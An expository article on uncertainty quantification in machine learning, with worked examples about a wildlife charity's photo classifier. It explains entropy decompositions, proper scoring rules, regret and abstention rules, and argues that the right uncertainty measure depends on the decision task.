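# Whether One Uncertainty Estimate Can Serve Every Task

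## What an uncertainty estimate is and what it is used for

An uncertainty estimate accompanies a machine-learning model's prediction and indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong, or how wrong it may be. It can be a single number, a pair of numbers or a whole probability distribution. Uncertainty quantification, the field that produces and evaluates these estimates, matters most where mistakes can cause serious harm, as in medical imaging or self-driving cars. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and for years they mostly compared them as competing ways to do a single task. A growing number now argue that there are several tasks, and that an estimate that is good for one may be poor for another.

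Suppose a wildlife charity uses a program to name the animals in photographs, and two photographs are hard to classify. One is blurred, and the other is sharp but shows a pangolin, an animal with only two examples in the training set. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, shows a blurred picture of a penguin that could pass for a seal or a beaver. More training would not help, because the picture does not contain enough information. Such ambiguous pictures are common. Kirchhof cites a study in which people disagreed about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes.

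Four people at the charity want an uncertainty estimate, each for a different reason:

- The manager of the service needs to know whether the program should answer at all or pass the photograph to a person. This is selective prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the doubtful ones to a human.
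- The engineer needs to know whether the photograph is unlike the training data, which is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.
- The holder of the labeling budget has thousands of unlabeled photographs and wants to pick the ones that will improve the retrained program most. This is active learning.
- The reader of the answer wants the chance that it is right, as a percentage that holds up over many photographs. That is a question of calibration.

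The program should probably abstain on both hard photographs and report a low chance of being right for each. But only the pangolin is unfamiliar, and it is also the only one worth labeling. An expert could easily identify it, and the label would add a third example of a rare animal, while the expert would also have to guess at the blurred picture. A score that is equally high for both photographs therefore works well for the manager but is useless to the engineer and the labeler, who need to tell the two apart.

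Success is also measured differently for each task. In *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measure selective prediction by the program's accuracy on the inputs it still answers as it abstains more often. They measure OOD detection by how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and active learning by how fast accuracy grows with each batch of labels.

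### From a model to a single number

A classifier normally outputs a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible outcome, such as 0.5 for penguin, 0.3 for seal and 0.2 for beaver. These probabilities express doubt, but they aren't always reliable. A neural network computes them with the softmax, a fixed formula at its last layer that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, however strange the input. Gal and Ghahramani sketch an input far from the training data that a network assigns to one class with probability 1. Networks also make confident mistakes on ordinary test images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows one that a network wrongly labeled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty.

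A single predictive distribution doesn't show how firmly the data support it. In an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. Recording that difference requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over predictive distributions. In practice, this is usually a handful of different predictions for the same input, from models that fit the training data about equally well.

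There are several ways to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights, updates it on the training data and samples networks from the resulting posterior. The exact calculation is intractable for neural networks, so everyone approximates it. Gal and Ghahramani's version of dropout runs the same input through the network many times at prediction time, switching off randomly chosen units on each run. A deep ensemble is cruder and very effective. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and average their probabilities.

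That average is again an ordinary predictive distribution, and the system usually reports it as its answer. To decide whether to abstain or raise a flag, however, the system must reduce the several predictions to one number per input, the uncertainty score, and compare it with a threshold. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tried fourteen ways to compute this score and found that the one proposed along with a method was sometimes not the best one for that method. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the method that produces the predictions and the measure that summarizes them as two largely independent choices. When a paper reports that ensembles are good at some task, the result applies to ensembles combined with a particular measure, and another measure on the same ensemble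 might do worse.

### Splitting the entropy in two

The most common score is entropy. The entropy of a predictive distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

The entropy of the averaged prediction serves as a measure of total uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, divide it as follows:

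total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Subtracting it from the entropy of their averaged prediction gives the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree. By convention, researchers use expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty (roughly, noise or missing information in the data) and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty (roughly, what the model has not learned), though they dispute exactly what both terms mean.

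If two equally plausible models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for two classes, their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of that average, is 0.693 nats. Each model's entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the expected entropy is 0.325 and the mutual information, which measures the models' disagreement, is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's entropy is 0.693, so the mutual information is zero.

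| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the row with (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the models favor different classes, yet the mutual information is close to zero because neither model favors its class by much. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) explains, when choosing which galaxies to have labeled, that "confident disagreement between possible models" raises mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg list the low value for mild disagreement among the criticisms of the measure.

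The mutual information matters to a labeler because, as Depeweg and colleagues show, it equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the model's weights once the label arrives. Before the label, each of the two disagreeing models above has probability 0.5 of being the right one, so the uncertainty about the model is 0.693 nats. If the label is the first class, then by Bayes' rule the model that gave this class 0.9 now has probability 0.9, the other has 0.1, and the uncertainty falls to 0.325 nats. The other label swaps these probabilities, so the drop is 0.368 nats either way, exactly the mutual information. When both models predict (0.5, 0.5), no label can favor one over the other and the drop is zero. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed choosing examples by this quantity, under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, before deep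 learning researchers took an interest in the idea.

Measures of uncertainty other than entropy can also be split. Depeweg and colleagues also split the variance of the outcome, using the law of total variance. If the two classes count as 0 and 1, the strongly disagreeing pair has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is average noise within each model and 0.16 is disagreement between them. For the same predictions, disagreement makes up 64% of the total variance but 53% of the total entropy.

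### Judging a score

Three statistics recur throughout the research on these tasks. Two of them look only at order.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. In OOD detection, the positive cases are the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two unfamiliar photographs have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and three familiar ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The unfamiliar photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible unfamiliar-familiar pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doubling every score would not change the AUROC. If wrong answers are the positive cases and right answers are the negative ones, AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

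Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. If one score orders four photographs A, B, C, D and another orders them A, C, B, D, the usual version (Spearman's) gives 0.8. Researchers compare how two scores rank the same inputs to see whether the scores are effectively the same. They also compare rankings of methods. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranks a set of methods once on each task and then measures how far the rankings agree.

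Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the photographs to which a calibrated program assigns an 80% chance of being right, it is right on about 80 in 100. A score can rank inputs perfectly without being calibrated. If a program assigns 99%, 95% and 90% to three groups of photographs whose true success rates are 80%, 70% and 60%, it ranks the groups correctly, but every percentage is too high. A program that is right on three photographs in four and assigns 75% to every photograph is calibrated, but these estimates don't help find the errors, and the AUROC is 0.5. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that calibration is also separate from accuracy, since accurate predictions may be miscalibrated and inaccurate ones calibrated.

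### From one estimate to a spectrum of tasks

The words aleatoric and epistemic come from risk analysis and reliability engineering. Paplhám and colleagues trace their use there to the 1990s and their arrival in machine learning to 2014. Deep learning started with simpler methods. The dropout method, presented at a conference in 2016, and deep ensembles, which followed in 2017, each produced a single, better predictive distribution and used it to measure uncertainty. Even then, that one estimate was used for two tasks, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested both its calibration and whether it showed more uncertainty on inputs from a different source.

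Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argued for estimating both epistemic uncertainty and noise. They said that modeling noise brings the larger gain with the large datasets common in vision, because epistemic uncertainty mostly disappears, but that an estimate of noise alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. Smith (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separated predictive entropy from mutual information to explain why mutual information seems to work for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to produce a confident error.

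Hüllermeier and Waegeman's introduction made the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty widely known in machine learning. They also describe the standard Bayesian objection that someone who must decide now, with current knowledge, may not need to know where the uncertainty comes from. They answer that the distinction becomes useful when the decision-maker can abstain, wait or gather more information, as in selective prediction and active learning.

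In 2024 Mucsányi and colleagues also rejected the pair. They reimplemented nineteen methods, tested them on thirteen tasks and concluded that "there is no general uncertainty", only a spectrum of tasks whose exact definition strongly influences which method is best. Kirchhof, one of Mucsányi's co-authors, proposed in his thesis the same year to write the task as a loss and train an estimator to predict that loss. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) object that researchers have promoted new measures as general competitors without asking which downstream task each one suits. Paplhám and colleagues now want anyone who offers an epistemic estimate to state the decision it is meant to support.

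### Three meanings of "one estimate"

Whether one estimate can serve every task depends on what counts as one estimate, and people on both sides of the argument switch between three definitions.

The strictest version of the claim is that **one number** per input can serve every task. Two inputs that two tasks should rank differently are enough to refute it in principle. Suppose two models both predict (0.5, 0.5) for input A, but predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) for input B. Total entropy is 0.693 for A and 0.673 for B, so a manager who abstains by total entropy drops A first. Mutual information is 0 for A and 0.205 for B, so a labeler who goes by disagreement picks B first. No single ranking can put both A and B first. The claim could still be nearly true in practice if such reversals are rare among real inputs or do little harm, but only experiments can settle that.

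A pair of numbers, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty, can serve more tasks than a single number because each user can weight the two differently. Paplhám and colleagues consider a system that abstains on some inputs to limit its expected loss and its regret on the rest. Regret is the part of the loss that the best possible predictor would have avoided. They prove that for every combination of these limits, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and true epistemic uncertainty, and only the weights change. A pair is therefore enough for this whole family of tasks, provided both numbers are accurate. The result does not cover out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the best score depends on how common an input is in each of the two sources and not on the labels.

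The loosest reading is **one full distribution**, from which each user computes whatever the task requires. Whether this works depends on which distribution is meant. In the table, the first three pairs of models have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so a user who sees only the averaged predictive distribution can't tell them apart. The average is enough for someone who must act now and whose losses depend only on the action and the outcome, but a labeler needs the second-order distribution. This reading is the hardest to refute, because users can compute total entropy, mutual information and many other quantities from the second-order distribution. Refuting it requires showing either that some task needs information the distribution does not contain, such as how common an input is, or that the distributions real networks produce are inaccurate enough for a purpose-built estimator to beat them.

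## How a decision fixes the measure of uncertainty

Suppose the charity's program predicts p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one more photograph and q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another, where the numbers are the probabilities of penguin, seal and beaver. A volunteer who must enter one species in a log will be wrong on half the photographs like p, whether she enters penguin or seal. On photographs like q she enters penguin and is wrong only 40% of the time. A colleague can phone the photographer and ask yes-or-no questions until he knows the species. He needs one question for p. For q he asks about the penguin first and needs a second question 40% of the time, for an average of 1.4 questions. So p is harder than q for the volunteer but easier for her colleague.

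### The lowest loss to expect

Decision theory turns this observation into a definition. Write z for the unknown outcome, p(z) for the probability someone gives it, and ℓ(a, z) for the loss if she takes action a and the outcome is z. Each action has an expected loss, Σ p(z) ℓ(a, z), summed over the outcomes. She picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes act. The loss she still expects is her uncertainty:

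H(p) = minₐ Σ p(z) ℓ(a, z)

The statistician Morris DeGroot published on measures of this kind in 1962, and Philip Dawid developed them in a 1998 technical report. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give a published account in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, where they call H the generalized entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) revived the idea for machine learning in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, at a time when papers in the field were using variances, entropies and densities to measure quantities they called by the same name. They argue that the choice of measure need not be arbitrary. Stating a loss determines the measure, so two people with different losses should not necessarily use the same one.

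With squared error, the action a is a number, such as a guess at how many seals are on a beach, and the loss is (a − z)², where z is the true number. The expected loss is the variance of z plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean of z. The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when the guess equals the mean, so the uncertainty is the variance. If the count is 2 or 4 with equal probability, the best guess is 3 and the uncertainty is 1.

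With log loss, the action a is a whole set of probabilities, and the loss is −ln a(z), which grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome z approaches zero. The expected loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(z) ln(p(z)/a(z)). The divergence is zero if a equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is p itself and the uncertainty is the entropy of p. Grünwald and Dawid consider log loss clearly appropriate for some gambling problems and for coding, which is in effect what the colleague on the phone is doing. In bits instead of nats, the entropies of p and q are 1 and 1.37. He needs an average of 1 question for p and 1.4 for q, the lowest averages possible with whole questions.

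With zero-one loss, the action is to name a single class, and the loss is 1 if that class is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss from naming class c is 1 − p(c). The volunteer should therefore name the most probable class, and her uncertainty is one minus the highest probability.

The Brier score, another common loss, codes the class that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the reported probabilities. The best report is again p, and the uncertainty is 1 − Σ p(c)².

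| Loss | Best action | Uncertainty | p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) | q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Report the probabilities | −Σ p(c) ln p(c) | 0.693 | 0.950 |
| Brier | Report the probabilities | 1 − Σ p(c)² | 0.500 | 0.560 |
| Zero-one | Name the top class | 1 − max p(c) | 0.500 | 0.400 |

q is more uncertain than p under log and Brier loss, but less uncertain under zero-one loss, so one number per photograph can't serve both a user with zero-one loss and a user with either of the others. The full predictive distribution can serve both, because every entry in the table is computed from it.

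The definition allows many measures of uncertainty, and only the decision can determine which one to use. H is always concave, which means that a half-and-half mixture of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two beliefs are on average. Someone who learns which of the two beliefs is right can still take the action she would have taken without knowing, so learning can't raise her expected loss. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves conversely that every concave function that is zero when the outcome is certain measures the expected loss from not knowing the outcome in some decision problem.

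Frankel and Kamenica's own definition differs slightly. They count only the loss that comes from not knowing the outcome, so they subtract what someone who knew it in advance would still lose. The two definitions agree whenever the right action leads to no loss, as in the table, but differ if some loss is unavoidable. If the program is certain that a seal is stranded, and the cheapest response is a $500 rescue, the minimal expected loss is $500 even though there is no uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica's definition gives an uncertainty of zero in this case, which seems the better use of the word.

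### Why two classes can hide the conflict

With only two classes, the log, Brier and zero-one measures always rank inputs in the same order. If t is the probability of one class, the three uncertainties are −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t), 2t(1 − t) and min(t, 1 − t). Each has the same value at t and 1 − t and increases as t goes from 0 to 0.5, so an input is more uncertain by all three measures the closer its probabilities are to even. The same ranking holds, apart from ties, for every concave measure that treats the two classes alike. A researcher who compared only how these measures rank inputs on two-class problems would therefore conclude that the choice of measure makes no difference.

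Zero-one loss and entropy still give uncertainties of different sizes, which matters when they are added up. Suppose an expert has time to check only one of two folders. The first holds one photograph, to which the program assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The second holds three photographs, each with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected number of errors is 0.5 in the first folder and 0.3 in the second, so the expert should check the first under zero-one loss. The expert would choose the second folder if the choice were based on total entropy, which is 0.693 nats for the first and 0.975 nats for the second.

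Unequal losses can reverse which of two predictions counts as more uncertain. Suppose a camera-trap photograph may show a poacher. Sending a ranger for nothing has a loss of 1, and missing a poacher has a loss of 9. If the probability of a poacher is t, the expected loss is 9t for doing nothing and 1 − t for sending the ranger, and the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. It peaks at 0.9 when t = 0.1. At t = 0.5 it is only 0.5, because sending the ranger is clearly the better action. Entropy gives the opposite order, with 0.325 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.693 at t = 0.5. Frankel and Kamenica show that in every problem with two actions, each right in one of two states, the uncertainty rises linearly to the threshold where the best action changes and then falls linearly.

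### Regret

So far, each person has acted on her own beliefs and used them to judge the result. Judging a forecast against something else, such as the true frequencies or another model, requires a loss function for forecasts. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that virtually any decision problem provides one. The forecast's loss is the loss someone would incur by acting as if the forecast were true.

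A forecaster who believes p can't do better, on average, than to report p, because the action that follows from p is by definition the one with the lowest expected loss under p. Scoring a forecast by the loss from the action it leads to is therefore a proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if p is the only report that achieves the lowest expected loss. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) lead to the same choice of class and get the same score.

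Regret is the price of acting on the wrong forecast. If the outcomes really follow the distribution p*, and someone acts on the forecast f, then

regret = (expected loss of the best action for f) − (expected loss of the best action for p*),

with both expectations taken under p*. Dawid and Musio call this quantity the discrepancy. For squared error it is the squared difference between the two means, for log loss the KL divergence, and for the Brier score the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. For zero-one loss it is the true probability of the class that is really most likely, minus the true probability of the class that the forecast favors.

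The loss also determines which of two forecasts is worse. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for seal and 0.3 for penguin. A forecast of 0.99 for seal is far too confident but leads to the right choice, so its zero-one regret is zero, while its log-loss regret is 0.778 nats. A forecast of 0.4 for seal leads to the wrong choice, so its zero-one regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while its log-loss regret is 0.184 nats.

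### Several plausible models

A system with several plausible models does not know p*, but it can treat each model's prediction as a candidate. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier use this idea to build three uncertainty measures for each scoring rule. Total uncertainty is the loss the system expects from acting on the average of the models' predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect if it could first learn which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which equals the expected regret of acting on the average.

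*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists the nine formulas for three common losses. Below, θ is one model's prediction, θ̄ is the average prediction, E is the average over models, and k is the top class of θ̄.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | entropy of θ̄ | E[entropy of θ] | E[Σ θ(c) ln(θ(c)/θ̄(c))] |
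| Brier | 1 − Σ θ̄(c)² | E[1 − Σ θ(c)²] | E[Σ (θ(c) − θ̄(c))²] |
| Zero-one | 1 − max θ̄(c) | E[1 − max θ(c)] | E[max θ(c) − θ(k)] |

The log row is the familiar split of total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. The general recipe therefore produces this split when the task is to report probabilities scored by log loss, and people with other tasks have no special reason to use it. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same family in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, and they include other members, such as one based on the spherical score.

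The epistemic terms can conflict even when there are only two classes, as three pairs of models show:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Log (mutual information) | Brier | Zero-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

In the second row the models disagree noticeably about the probabilities, but both favor the first class. The system would name that class even if it learned which model was right, so learning this would prevent no errors and the zero-one epistemic uncertainty is zero. In the third row the models' probabilities barely differ, but they favor different classes, and learning which model is right would lower the expected error rate from 50% to 45%. Mutual information is therefore higher for the second pair, even though zero-one epistemic uncertainty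 is higher for the third.

The shape of H explains why. For two classes, zero-one uncertainty plotted against t rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.5, then falls in a straight line. Epistemic uncertainty is the height of the curve at the average prediction minus the average height at the individual predictions. If all the predictions are on the same side of the peak, their heights lie on one straight line and the difference is zero. Entropy and Brier uncertainty curve everywhere, so any disagreement between the models makes the difference positive. For any strictly proper rule, epistemic uncertainty is zero only if all the models make the same prediction.

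Hofman and colleagues warn that the zero-one term is "blind to finer-grained uncertainty". This doesn't matter for the volunteer, who enters only one species, but it would be a serious defect for the reader who wants an accurate percentage. If one model gave a class 51% and another gave the same class 99%, the term would count them as agreeing perfectly.

Choosing the loss does not fully determine the epistemic term. Kotelevskii and Panov point out that regret involves two distributions, the truth and the prediction someone acts on, and that either can be represented by the individual models or by their average. For the pair in the first row, log loss gives 0.368, the mutual information, if each model in turn is treated as the truth and the system acts on the average. If the average is treated as the truth and the system acts on a single model, the result is 0.511. If single models serve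 as both, it is 0.879. None of these versions was consistently best in Kotelevskii and Panov's experiments. The decision still narrows the choice, because the regret of acting on a single model is irrelevant to a system that always acts on the average.

In the same experiments, Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of twenty networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, using different scoring rules as the training loss. They then measured uncertainty with either the same rule or a different one, and checked how well it detected unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. Using the same rule for training and measurement gave consistently good results, while using different rules sometimes gave poor ones. But the volunteer can't use zero-one loss for both, because it is not differentiable. Kotelevskii and Panov left it out of training for that reason, and she would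 have to train with another loss.

The recipe also works beyond classification. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) applies it to numerical predictions, with losses such as the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast distribution with the number that occurred. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes the minimal expected loss for language-model answers in tasks including translation and summarization, using losses suited to each task. That minimal expected loss predicted answer quality better than the alternatives on most tasks and metrics, and was competitive on the rest.

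### When nobody knows the loss

All of this requires a loss function, which users often can't state. Anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms of rationality has one in principle, but few people could say how many wasted trips equal one missed poacher. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention two substitutes from Bayesian statistics. An intrinsic loss is a default that compares probability distributions directly, for example by KL divergence, regardless of how they will be used. With a random loss, the user treats the loss as unknown and averages over the candidates.

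For two-action problems, Frankel and Kamenica scale the costs of the two kinds of error to sum to 1 and call the threshold r. The uncertainty is then t(1 − r) if t is at most r, and (1 − t)r otherwise. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average uncertainty is t(1 − t)/2, a quarter of the Brier uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about the costs therefore has a reason to use the Brier measure. But giving every threshold equal weight is itself a judgment about costs, and a bad one for the ranger, whose threshold is known to be low.

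The ranking of photographs p and q can depend on such a judgment. Suppose someone can't decide between log and zero-one loss, and adds the two uncertainties with weights w and 1 − w. Then q ranks first if w is above 0.28, and p if it is below. Whoever sets a default weight has in effect chosen whose errors matter more.

Success at some tasks also cannot be broken down into a loss for each input. How well a program abstains depends on the order in which it drops inputs, so one can judge a score only by comparing it with the other scores. Hofman and colleagues prove that the recipe still holds for this task, provided that the total uncertainty uses the same loss that is used to evaluate the answered inputs.

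### What a model expects and what happens

The argument also assumes that the beliefs are sound, starting with the list of possible outcomes. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a program that tells cats from dogs and receives a picture of a pigeon. The formulas require a true probability of "cat" for that picture, and there is no good way to define one. A rare breed of dog doesn't cause this problem, because it is still a dog. The minimal expected loss for the pigeon is calculated as if the picture must show a cat or a dog.

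Sometimes a person can't settle on a single set of probabilities. Suppose she knows only that an animal is either a seal or a penguin, and that the chance of a seal is between 0.3 and 0.6. If she names the seal, she may be wrong up to 70% of the time, and if she names the penguin, up to 60%. If she flips a fair coin, she will be wrong half the time, whatever the truth is. One half is also the largest zero-one uncertainty of any belief in her range. Grünwald and Dawid prove more generally that, under broad conditions, the most uncertain belief in a set has a best action that also minimizes the worst-case expected loss. The loss-based measure therefore remains useful to someone who wants a guarantee.

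The more common trouble is a definite belief that is wrong. A Bayes act is optimal only by the standards of whoever holds the belief. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore separate three quantities that other papers have run together:

- A model's uncertainty is the loss it expects from its own best action.
- Its performance is the average loss of that action when the outcomes come from an outside source, such as expert labels.
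- The dispersion of the data is the loss that someone who knew the outside source's probabilities would still expect.

Performance equals dispersion plus regret. For squared error, this is the textbook result that mean squared error equals variance plus squared bias.

Suppose the program gives penguin a probability of 0.9 for a certain kind of photograph, and experts label 70% of such photographs as seals and the rest as penguins. Under zero-one loss, the program's uncertainty is 0.1. Its actual error rate is 0.7, which is the sum of dispersion and regret and does not include the program's figure of 0.1. Dispersion is 0.3, because even the best constant answer, seal, would be wrong that often, and regret is the remaining 0.4.

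A model's predictive variance can also be far too high. Bickford Smith and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of curves, to just two points on an S-shaped curve and compare its predictions with noisy data from the whole curve. Halfway between the two points, their settings imply a predictive variance of about 0.97, but the expected squared error is only 0.01 because the model's prediction of zero happens to be exactly right. Far to the right of both points, the variance and the expected squared error are both about 1.01. This agreement is a coincidence. The model's prediction there returns to its prior mean of zero with a variance of 1, and the curve happens to level off at 1.

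The formal link between uncertainty and performance is weak. If a model's designers intend it to approximate the outside source and judge estimates by squared error, then the model's uncertainty is the best estimate of its performance based on the model's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this but note that the estimate has no general guarantee of accuracy. They conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model, and that users need to check it against outside data. Hofman and colleagues attach a similar condition to their own measures, saying that matching the loss to the task helps only if the spread of the models' predictions is reasonably faithful. A user with a poor ensemble may therefore gain more from improving the ensemble than from changing the formula.

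## Abstaining, spotting errors and stating probabilities

A program that sometimes mislabels photographs can limit the harm from its errors by declining to answer, by flagging doubtful answers for review, or by stating the probability that its answer is correct and leaving the decision to the reader. All three depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong. The true chance of error for each photograph would be enough to do all three well. But programs only estimate that chance, and an estimate that works for one of these purposes can fail at another.

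### When to decline

Suppose the charity pays an expert whenever its program abstains. Let the price be ε, in units where a wrong label costs 1, and let r(x) be the expected loss of the program's best answer for photograph x. Answering costs r(x) on average and abstaining costs ε. The decision on one photograph doesn't affect the others, so the program should simply take the cheaper option each time:

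answer if r(x) ≤ ε, abstain if r(x) > ε

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970 while working on character recognition. Under zero-one loss, r(x) is one minus the highest probability, so if abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3, the program should answer whenever it gives some class a probability of at least 0.7. Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.45 for the earlier photographs, with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The program should answer q, where its expected loss is 0.40, and abstain on p, where its expected loss would be 0.50. Entropy is higher for q, so a manager who used it to choose one photograph for the expert would send q when p should go.

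Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that r(x) then consists only of noise, so the rule is a threshold on aleatoric uncertainty. The rule has the same form for a program that has learned from limited data, except that the program compares ε with its total uncertainty.

Often nobody can name a price, so the manager may instead fix the share of photographs that the program must answer, or limit the error rate among its answers. As Paplhám and colleagues note, earlier work showed that a threshold on the same expected loss also solves these versions, but its value changes. The threshold can be higher than the permitted error rate. If three photographs have expected losses of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20, the program can answer all three with an average error of 10%, although the last answer has a 20% chance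 of being wrong.

### Ranking for every level of abstention

Benchmarks usually lower the share of inputs that are answered in steps, from all of them to almost none, and average the loss on the inputs that remain. Hofman and colleagues prove which ranking of the inputs minimizes this average.

An ordering of n photographs can be scored by keeping only the first, then the first two, and so on up to all n, and adding up the mean expected loss of the kept photographs each time. The photograph in position j belongs to every kept set of size j or more, and it contributes 1/k of its expected loss to the mean of a set of size k. Its total weight is therefore 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n, which shrinks as j grows. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products is smallest when the largest weights are paired with the smallest values, so the best order runs from the lowest expected loss to the highest.

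For example, if three photographs have expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. In the best order, the mean losses of the kept photographs are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, which average 0.18. In the reverse order, they are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, which average 0.43.

Total uncertainty is the program's own estimate of its expected loss, computed with whatever loss the manager uses to judge the answers. Hofman and colleagues tested this on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the kind of forest on a patch of land from map data. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of 20 decision trees with at most five levels of branching. They ranked 10,000 test cases by total uncertainty, once each for log, Brier and zero-one loss, and judged each ranking by all three losses. The table gives the average loss over all levels of abstention, so lower is better.

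| Loss used to judge the answers | Ranked by log uncertainty | Ranked by Brier uncertainty | Ranked by zero-one uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

If the theory held exactly in practice, the lowest figure in each row would be the one where the two losses match. That happens only in the last row, where the matched score lowers the loss by 13% compared with entropy, far more than the variation between the three runs. In the other two rows, a mismatched score came out ahead by 0.001 or 0.002, well within that variation. Hofman and colleagues say that the experiment validates the theory and that the effect is most pronounced for zero-one loss. A more cautious reading is that matching clearly helps for zero-one loss, and that Brier uncertainty was about as good as the matched score for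 the other two. The proof concerns true expected losses, which a small forest of shallow trees only estimates.

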